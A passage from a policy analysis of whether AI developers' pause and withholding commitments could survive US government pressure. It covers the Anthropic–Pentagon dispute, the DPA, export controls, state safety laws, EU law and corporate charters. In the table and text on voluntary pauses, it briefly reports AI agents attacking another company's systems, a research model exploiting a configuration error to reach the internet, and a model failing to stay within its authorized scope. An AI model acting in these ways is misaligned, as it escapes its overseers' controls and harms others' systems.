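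Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In her view, Congress had meant to protect government systems from dangers such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The majority's reading also affects frontier safety frameworks. Suppose the developer in the running example supplied its biology model to the Pentagon but trained it to refuse questions about weapons. Under this reading, that training could count as manipulation, however good the reason for it. The reading fits less well if the developer never supplies the model, because the Pentagon's systems would contain no product to manipulate. The Pentagon could still look for grounds to exclude the developer's other models.

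On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower purpose. On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

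The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force for now, so defense contractors have to keep Claude out of covered work, but Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

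### The safety policy published on the same day

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, which dropped its pause commitment. Given the timing, one might reasonably suspect that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments to please the Pentagon.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite, chiefly competition from less careful rivals, did not include the Pentagon's threat. The closest it came to mentioning pressure from Washington was a remark about an anti-regulatory climate, which concerned the prospects for regulation rather than military contracts.

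The court record doesn't show a link either. Lin's statement of the undisputed facts covers the meeting and the emails between Amodei and Michael from December to March, but does not mention the RSP. Hegseth was demanding changes to contract terms, so dropping the pause commitment met none of his demands, and Anthropic refused those demands two days later. The Pentagon had been pressing the company for months, so the dispute could have influenced the rewrite without leaving a trace, but the shared date is weak evidence that it did.

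In the same week that Anthropic kept one promise despite the defense secretary's threats, it abandoned another that no official is known to have challenged. It cited competition, which should worry anyone relying on a pause commitment at least as much as the Pentagon's threat does.

### What the case says about pausing or withholding

The dispute is some evidence that a developer's leaders will refuse a government demand even when refusing could do their company serious financial harm. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts. These are the company's own estimates, and Lin's injunction limited the damage. But Amodei refused before he knew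 that a court would help.

The episode is weaker evidence that Anthropic would refuse to hand over a withheld model. The two restrictions it defended were narrow, and it had already agreed to give up most of the others. Refusing to change a contract also required no action from its staff. A developer with a withheld model could refuse just as passively at first, but continuing to refuse after receiving a DPA order could be a crime, and Anthropic never had to decide whether to do that.

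The punishment would also work differently against a developer that was withholding a model. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk didn't get the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and the Pentagon had to stop using Claude altogether. Officials who wanted a withheld model would gain little by banning its developer. They might gain more by threatening a ban, since the developer would have to weigh one unreleased model against its business with every defense contractor. That threat has become more credible since the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

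Hegseth never issued an order under the DPA, so Anthropic never had to reject one and no judge had to decide whether the Act would have supported it. If the Pentagon tried to compel Anthropic again, it would have to explain why it now needed technology that the president had said "we don't need".

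## Has the government since pushed developers to release models or to hold them back?

The government has mostly pushed developers to hold models back. Between June and September 2026, federal officials made Anthropic take two models offline, had OpenAI narrow a launch, and asked both companies to keep new models from a British testing body until American testers had seen them. Over the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own training, and senior officials said that companies were free to stop.

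These episodes are closer to the promises in the frameworks than the February dispute over usage restrictions was, because they concern who gets a model and when. But in the federal interventions the government was usually more cautious than the developer, so those interventions are only weak evidence of how it would treat a developer more cautious than itself.

### The June order

Officials became worried in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a senior official who called the model a "red flashing light". A White House team spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review. In May David Sacks, a venture investor and Trump's former AI czar, persuaded the president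 to scrap it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, pushed for a replacement. Trump signed a slimmer order on 2 June.

Under the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorized a mandatory license or preclearance.

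*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) summarizes an analysis by lawyers at WilmerHale, who concluded that developers still decide whether to take part and when to release their models. The government gets no formal right to approve, reject or modify a model. Its access is limited to a maximum of 30 days, and developers have no duty to wait that long before release.

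The order does little to push a developer to release a model it means to withhold. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they never start for a developer that plans no release. The tests also cover only cyber skills, so the biology model in the running example would qualify only if it were also good at hacking.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to an unreleased model before any outside customer has it. It could probably do so without breaking a non-deployment commitment, since the order provides for limits on use and disclosure, and letting testers probe a model on the developer's servers is very different from giving a ministry the weights. But officials would then know what the model could do.

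### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which was already public. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* attributes the controls to fear that people could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails, and says the White House had to use export law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law.

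Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the episode on Fox News on 20 September. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *백악관 "미국 정부, AI 문제 발생했을 때 대처할 수단 있다"*, he said the government had credible evidence of cyber problems with a leading developer's model, the developer received a letter, and the model stayed down until the developer had fixed the problems. He cited this as proof that Washington already had the tools it needed.

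Export controls normally restrict what goes to foreigners. A public chatbot serves users everywhere, so a company that can't reliably tell foreigners from Americans presumably has to switch it off for both. The law works well for holding a model back because it lets officials forbid a transfer. It doesn't let them demand one, so the Pentagon could not have used the same letter to obtain a model that Anthropic was keeping to itself.

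Anthropic defied Defense Secretary Hegseth in February, when he had only threatened to use the law, but it took the models down in June. This is some evidence that the company obeys a formal legal measure even after refusing a contract demand. The evidence is limited because obeying in June meant being more careful than Anthropic had planned, while supplying a withheld model under an order would mean being less careful.

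The restrictions eased on 26 June, when Commerce cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organizations, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm. On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

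Ten days later the arrangement looked more permanent. Anthropic had chosen the early users of Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government now had to approve both companies' lists of early users (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

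### The request about Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. In September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American. The Greek news site enikos.gr gives details of the report.

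Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, and announced that only a group of US organizations could use the model while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received the model, but noted that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI may have declined the request, or it may have come too late to affect that model.

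The request had a downside for safety. AISI is one of the best-resourced public testing bodies in the world, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director. If American testing falls behind, a model could reach approved customers with fewer independent checks than before.

The government's actions also show that officials want to limit other people's access to models while keeping or improving their own. In June they kept models from the public, in July they helped choose the first customers, and in September they put their own access ahead of a close ally's. A developer that withheld a model from the public would fit this pattern, but one that also withheld it from Washington would be breaking what a senior official had called policy.

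### Is this licensing?

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the administration reportedly finished it but declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is effectively a licensing system. He says no single step creates such a system, but the government now sets the standards that models must meet, decides who sees them early and approves their release. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have good reason to take part.

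The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a right-leaning technology think tank, had made much the same criticism in *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June. It described the order as a de facto preapproval regime and cited the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation. The White House rejects the description. Weeks after the June interventions, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that a central agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would never happen under Trump, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

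Conner seems to be right about the effect, since OpenAI did wait for clearance before its broad launch, but "licensing" may suggest more order than there is. A licensing agency publishes its criteria and gives reasons that an applicant can challenge in court, whereas here a company has to guess. This is largely Conner's own complaint. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

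Conner wrote again in October, listing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) what remained unknown about the framework, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Because of this secrecy, the public can't compare any terms developers may have agreed to on government access with the non-deployment commitments in their safety frameworks.

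### How Washington responded when developers paused

Developers also held back on their own initiative, and the table lists the main cases.

| What the developer did | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models it meant to release (August) | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | To secure its research systems after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because its Astra model might reach a critical cyber threshold |
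| Anthropic paused training of unreleased models (summer) | Several weeks | Incidents that came to light in late July |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Reports differ on whether it delayed or scrapped the release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
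| Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run (30 November) | Training moved to January | To slow the pace of development |

OpenAI's August pause is the closest of these to an if-then commitment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused the run partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra might cross a threshold in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. OpenAI described the wider security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

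Of the cases listed, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to withholding a finished model. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

The next day Trump had lunch at the White House with AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He promised that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, and said that the race with China would have a winner, a loser and no second place. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) covers both these remarks and OpenAI's delay, and reports no complaint from him about the delay. Trump was promising that the government would not limit AI, and did not say whether companies could limit it themselves.

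Two of Trump's advisers said that developers could slow down on their own. On 12 September Amodei called for leading developers to slow down together, with government help. Sacks replied on X the next day that he supported any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but he told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Kratsios told Fox News that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop, and that nobody needed to force it.

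Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei over usage restrictions, took a similar position on 16 September. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he opposed government ownership of AI companies and suggested that they could voluntarily pause some work while studying the risks.

These officials were turning down Amodei's request for government help with the competition problem that had led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Telling Anthropic that it may stop alone does not solve that problem. Still, Sacks and Kratsios said on the record that a developer may halt work it considers unsafe, and neither mentioned an exception for models the government might want.

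### Did anyone order a developer to restart or hand over a model?

No such order appears in the published accounts of these pauses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* attributes the restart on 1 October to completed security tests and fixes, and mentions no government pressure. OpenAI also restarted under tighter limits. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, and a government pushing for speed would be unlikely to choose that condition. The federal interventions that Conner described in August all restricted access to models.

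This does not prove that nobody asked. The reports of the restart are short news items based largely on OpenAI's own statement. The Journal reported that White House officials regularly held calls with Altman and Anthropic executives. A request made on such a call might never become public, and officials could also classify an order. The government may not have needed to demand GPT-6.1 Astra, because the voluntary framework gives it a way to examine a model before release. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had already given the government that access.

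### The White House accord and the new Congress

On the day of the lunch, Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and non-binding, with no firm deadlines in the original text and no clear consequences for a company that ignores it.

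On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for safety measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and must announce a process for internal controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco.

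The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", which nobody has yet fully defined. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported this along with an official's account to Semafor.

None of the announced deadlines requires a company to stop training, withhold a model or supply one to the government. The meeting took place three days after Anthropic announced its November pause, but CNA's summary of the White House statement doesn't mention the pause. The auditors could matter more over time, because if their findings reach officials, the government will learn some of what Biden's reporting rule was meant to reveal about unreleased models.

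Congress will change hands in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. Hearings could reveal the unpublished framework and any private requests that developers have received.

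New legislation will be harder to pass. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Trump can veto any such law, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Neither proposal would help a developer trying to keep a model from the government.

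### Why a long pause in a crisis would be different

The pauses of 2026 did Washington very little harm. OpenAI's earlier models stayed on sale while it fixed its systems, and other American developers kept working. In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Even if every American developer had joined in, an 11-day pause would have used up about 6 percent of a six-month lead. A nine-month pause by all of them could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed.

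Sacks's tolerance already has this limit. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of Amodei's worries, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", but he also said he did not want to stop, because China would race ahead if Americans paused all development. He added that developers who couldn't make their products safe should step aside for people who could. That position is easy to hold when several laboratories are comparable, but nobody could take the place of a developer far ahead of its rivals.

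The 2026 pauses also dealt with problems that officials themselves wanted fixed, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. In a crisis, the government and a developer could want different things. Suppose a developer has withheld a model because it can break widely used encryption, and a hostile state then begins attacking American banks with a similar one. The government would want the model for the same ability that led the developer to withhold it. Officials are already thinking about AI and encryption. At the December meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption.

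The officials most worried about AI might then press hardest for the model. Bessent wanted closer review of new models because he feared for the banks, and an attack on them would give him a strong reason to want the best available model to defend them. The June order already directs the Homeland Security Department to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

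If the government went to court over a withheld model, the developer could still quote what Sacks and Kratsios said in September to argue that it had done just what they recommended. Judge Lin used the government's contradictions against it in the Anthropic case, so the argument might carry some weight. But remarks on X and on television don't bind the president, and the government could answer that they concerned ordinary commercial decisions in peacetime.

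Trump's policy has also changed quickly. He scrapped one order in May and signed another in June that disclaimed any licensing power. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced a public model offline. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, told the Journal in September that the administration was "still trying to figure out where it will land".

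## Can state laws, company charters or contracts protect a promise from a federal order?

If officials stopped tolerating pauses in a crisis, a developer would need a protection that did not depend on their goodwill. State law, European law, the company's own charter and the terms on which it builds and sells models would not defeat a valid federal order. A few of them could make the order public or reduce what the government could collect under it, and several are more useful against an informal request. This section considers what each would do for the developer in the running example, which receives a Defense Production Act (DPA) order on 1 March 2027 to deliver its biology model's weights to the Pentagon by 30 April.

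### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. Both apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York lawmakers copied most of this in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months before the order in the example.

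Neither state specifies what a developer must promise. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, but it doesn't have to include a commitment to pause or withhold anything. A developer that leaves such a commitment out of the framework it files therefore has no state-law duty to keep it. Anthropic files a framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

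The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarizes it as prohibiting deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own policy allowed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it because it would "provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The amendment repealed that version, and the replacement has no such ban.

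| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does supplying a single customer count as deployment? | Yes, if a third party can use, modify or copy the model. No, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it | Same |
| Does the law cover dangers from federal use? | No. "Lawful activity of the federal government" is not a catastrophic risk | Same |
| What if the law conflicts with a federal contract? | It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms | No provision |
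| What if it conflicts with federal law? | It does not apply where federal law preempts it | No provision |
| What must a developer do after a material change to its framework? | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same |
| What is the largest penalty for breaking the framework? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty? | The attorney general | The attorney general |

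The two state laws define deployment more clearly than the RSP does. Neither defines "third party", but if the term includes federal agencies, sending the weights to the Pentagon is a deployment even though the public never sees the model. Letting government testers examine the model beforehand is not a deployment.

The exclusion for federal activity covers much of what the developer is worried about. If the Pentagon used the model for lawful defensive research on pathogens and something went wrong, the danger might fall outside the framework that state law requires. An offensive biological weapons program would be illegal under US law, so the exclusion would not cover it. The exclusion also would not clearly cover a spy's theft of the weights from a Pentagon network, so the developer could still argue that state law obliged it to consider how well the Pentagon would guard them.

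California's clause on federal contracts applies even without compulsion. A developer could sign an ordinary agreement to supply a model without its filters, and to the extent that the agreement strictly conflicted with SB 53, the company would no longer owe California compliance with that part of its framework. Legislators presumably wanted to avoid obstructing federal purchasing, but the clause lets a company escape the duty by agreeing to what the Pentagon asks. New York has no such clause. A developer that volunteered there would have to argue that federal law protects contractors from state rules that interfere with federal work, which is harder than citing an exemption in the statute.

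### Why a valid order would prevail

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A company that cannot obey both must obey the federal law. A court would apply this rule whether or not the state law has a preemption clause, as California's does and New York's does not.

The DPA's rules lead to the same result. A conflict with state law is not among the listed grounds for rejecting a rated order, and the Act's liability shield covers penalties as well as damages, so neither attorney general could expect to collect a fine from a developer that obeyed. The fine would hardly matter to a large company anyway. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

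All this assumes that the order is valid. If a court decided that the DPA does not cover a model its developer has never sold, the order would have no force and the state duties would stand. While the case was pending, the developer could also cite those duties, at best as a supporting argument, to contend that a court should not read a Korean War statute as displacing two states' safety laws unless Congress clearly said so.

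The state laws might also be weaker by March 2027. President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI rules in December 2025, and the next month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court, on grounds that include conflict with existing federal regulations (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). In April the department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*). The department's complaint is based on equal protection, which has little bearing on safety frameworks. But xAI also argues that the law compels speech and regulates conduct outside Colorado, and opponents of SB 53 or the RAISE Act could try similar arguments. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating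 the task force does not displace any state law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

A bipartisan draft House bill released in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would likely suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

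### What the duty to publish could still do

If the order is valid, or the developer decides not to fight it, the developer must publish a report on the model by 30 April, the day it delivers the weights. The report must cover the model's intended uses, any general restrictions, and summaries of the risk assessments. If the developer changed its framework that day to permit the delivery, it would have until 30 May to publish the new text and its reasons. Someone reading the company's website could then learn that a customer had received a model the company had called too dangerous to release.

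The developer may redact these documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. If the Pentagon classified the order, the public report might be only a few lines long, and federal secrecy law would override any state duty to publish more. The duty works best when the order is unclassified and officials would simply prefer to keep it quiet.

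Both states also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer under a secrecy order could stay silent, but it would take a legal risk if it kept telling customers that its safeguards applied to everyone. The laws therefore cannot stop a company from breaking its promise under a federal order, but they make it harder for the company to claim that it kept the promise.

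In California, an employee responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The developer may not retaliate, and a court can order it to undo any retaliation while the case continues. These protections do not shield an employee from federal prosecution for revealing classified information.

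Outsiders have no comparable route. New York expressly rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer advocates sued five leading AI companies anyway on 12 November 2026, seeking to halt further development. If a judge ordered a halt, a developer would have a much firmer basis for refusing the Pentagon than its own policy. But an injunction based on state law would give way to a valid federal order, just as the statutes do, and the government could ask a court to lift or narrow the injunction.

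### European law

The European Union's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe. Companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. Williams and Freund note that the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market.

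They also agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using such a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That is closer to a pause commitment than anything in the two state laws, though the developer sets the criteria.

None of this would stop a delivery to the Pentagon. The duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, which doesn't happen when a California developer supplies a model only to an American agency. The Act also excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the developer later sold the same model in Europe, the AI Office could ask what had happened to the safeguards, but the Pentagon would already have its copy. Storing the weights in Europe would not help much, because American courts can order an American company to hand over things it controls abroad.

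### Boards, trusts and charters

A company's founders can write its purpose into its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the aim of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That status helps the company refuse a request. If the Pentagon offered a lucrative contract for a withheld model, the directors could decline and tell any shareholder who complained that the charter allowed them to put safety ahead of revenue.

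A public benefit purpose is much less useful against a federal order. Directors of a Delaware company, such as Anthropic, breach their duties if they knowingly make it break the law, even if its charter commits it to a public benefit. The board could fund a legal challenge and use every available ground for rejecting the order. But if the courts upheld the order, the directors could not cite the charter as a reason to keep refusing. The purpose is also broad enough to justify complying, since a director might sincerely believe that arming a democratic government against a hostile state serves humanity.

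Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the chief executive wanted to hand over the weights without challenging the order, the trustees could in principle install directors who would replace him. But the developer in the example has only 15 working days to answer the order, so trustees who learned of it late would probably not have time to act.

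The founders also jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the Trust if employees side with them. This arrangement lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, when a 450-day transition begins. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might object more quickly to a secret deal or a conflict of interest than to a lawful delivery that made a catastrophe more likely.

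The Trust might at least learn of a government demand. In April 2026 Anthropic amended the RSP to require regular briefings for the trustees and to let them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But officials could restrict what the company told trustees who lacked security clearance. None of these powers lets the trustees block a delivery to a government. As the two accounts describe it, the share structure covers elections and stockholder votes, not state demands.

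OpenAI has a stronger oversight body on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained assurances that the committee could require safeguards and even halt a release. The committee could have kept OpenAI from voluntarily supplying a withheld model, if delivery to one agency counted as a release. But its authority is over the company's management, and its vote against a valid order would give OpenAI no more right to disobey than Anthropic has.

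### Contracts and design choices

A developer can try to arrange its business so that an order would get the government less. For example, it could sell every customer the same monitored service on its own servers, under terms that exclude the model weights and let the company update its safeguards. That would strengthen its case for rejecting a rated order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms.

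The Commerce Department can still override the rejection. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic also showed that the more control a supplier keeps, the more easily officials can describe it as one that might fail them in a war. A contract governs only what the developer sells, so these terms would not cover a model it has kept to itself.

A contract with the Pentagon gives a developer's promise limited protection. Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's usage restrictions before demanding their removal. The government keeps its statutory powers when it signs a contract, so it could accept a clause on safeguards one year and use the DPA the next, and the developer could at most hope for compensation.

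A developer could easily promise to announce, within a few days and wherever the law allows, any government demand for an unreleased model, a lowered safeguard or a resumed training run. Anthropic has made no such promise. The promise would work best against quiet requests, which officials might not make if they expected them to become public. The government could defeat it by classifying the request. A developer could respond by regularly stating that it had received no demands and stopping once it received one, but readers would not know whether it had stopped because of a secret order or because it had changed lawyers.

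It would be harder to hide activity from outside evaluators stationed inside the company, who might notice that a halted run had restarted or that engineers were packaging weights for delivery. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. The evaluators would still have no power to stop anything, they would probably need security clearances to see the relevant work, and the government could end up choosing them. Evaluators who reported to officials would also tell the government which unreleased models were worth demanding.

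Leaving the model untrained is the most effective design choice, because then there is nothing to hand over. An order to train it from scratch would be even harder to enforce than an order to resume a halted run. A developer could get part of this benefit by keeping dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data, though a government with the weights could try to add the missing skill with further training.

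A developer has to make this choice early, because it usually learns what a model can do by training and testing it, and by then officials can ask for a saved copy even if the run was halted. Deleting a dangerous model might be lawful before anyone demands it but could be a crime after an order arrives.

Declining to train also puts a developer at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. If a rival trains a comparable model, the government can buy that one, so the developer has avoided taking part but changed little else. This collective-action problem led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment.

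### What Congress could change

The most reliable protection would have to come from Congress, because federal law can limit federal orders. The simplest proposal is to narrow the DPA. Baker argues that the law should state clearly whether it covers products a company does not ordinarily supply, and Congress could settle this by limiting compelled contracts to things the company already offers for sale. Congress could also require a judge's approval before a company had to deliver anything it could not get back, such as model weights.

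Lawmakers could make either change when they next extend the DPA, and free-market critics such as Grabow might support them. The main argument against narrowing the DPA is that, in an emergency, the government might need the broad reading to order a product that nobody sells yet. Lawmakers who remember the ventilator shortage may be reluctant to give up that power to protect AI companies. Narrowing the DPA also would not affect the Selective Service Act's power over "articles or materials".

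Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the rules for military AI. He argues that if it had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the DPA threat would never have arisen. That is plausible for February, when the argument was about usage restrictions. Such legislation would do less for a developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for anyone to have. It could even weaken that developer's position, since the Pentagon could answer its worries by pointing to the rules Congress had written.

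Congress usually puts rules of this kind in the annual defense bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House and Senate versions in many ways reflect lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power, and that their reforms include frameworks for supply-chain risk. Those frameworks could make it harder to repeat the punishment of Anthropic, but they would not limit an order under the Defense Production Act.

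Other bills would give the government more power to stop developers. Under a bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In the running example, one department might then want the biology model shut down while another wanted it delivered. The president, who oversees both departments, would settle the dispute, and the bill would give the developer no right to refuse either one.

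A federal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks would be more useful than a state one. The DPA overrides conflicting state law, but another federal statute would have the same rank as the DPA. The June draft would create federal duties on catastrophic risk, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them. If Congress also barred DPA orders that require a developer to breach those standards, a company would have legal grounds to refuse such an order from the Pentagon. Without that provision, a court might well decide that the older DPA, with its broad powers and liability shield, still controlled.

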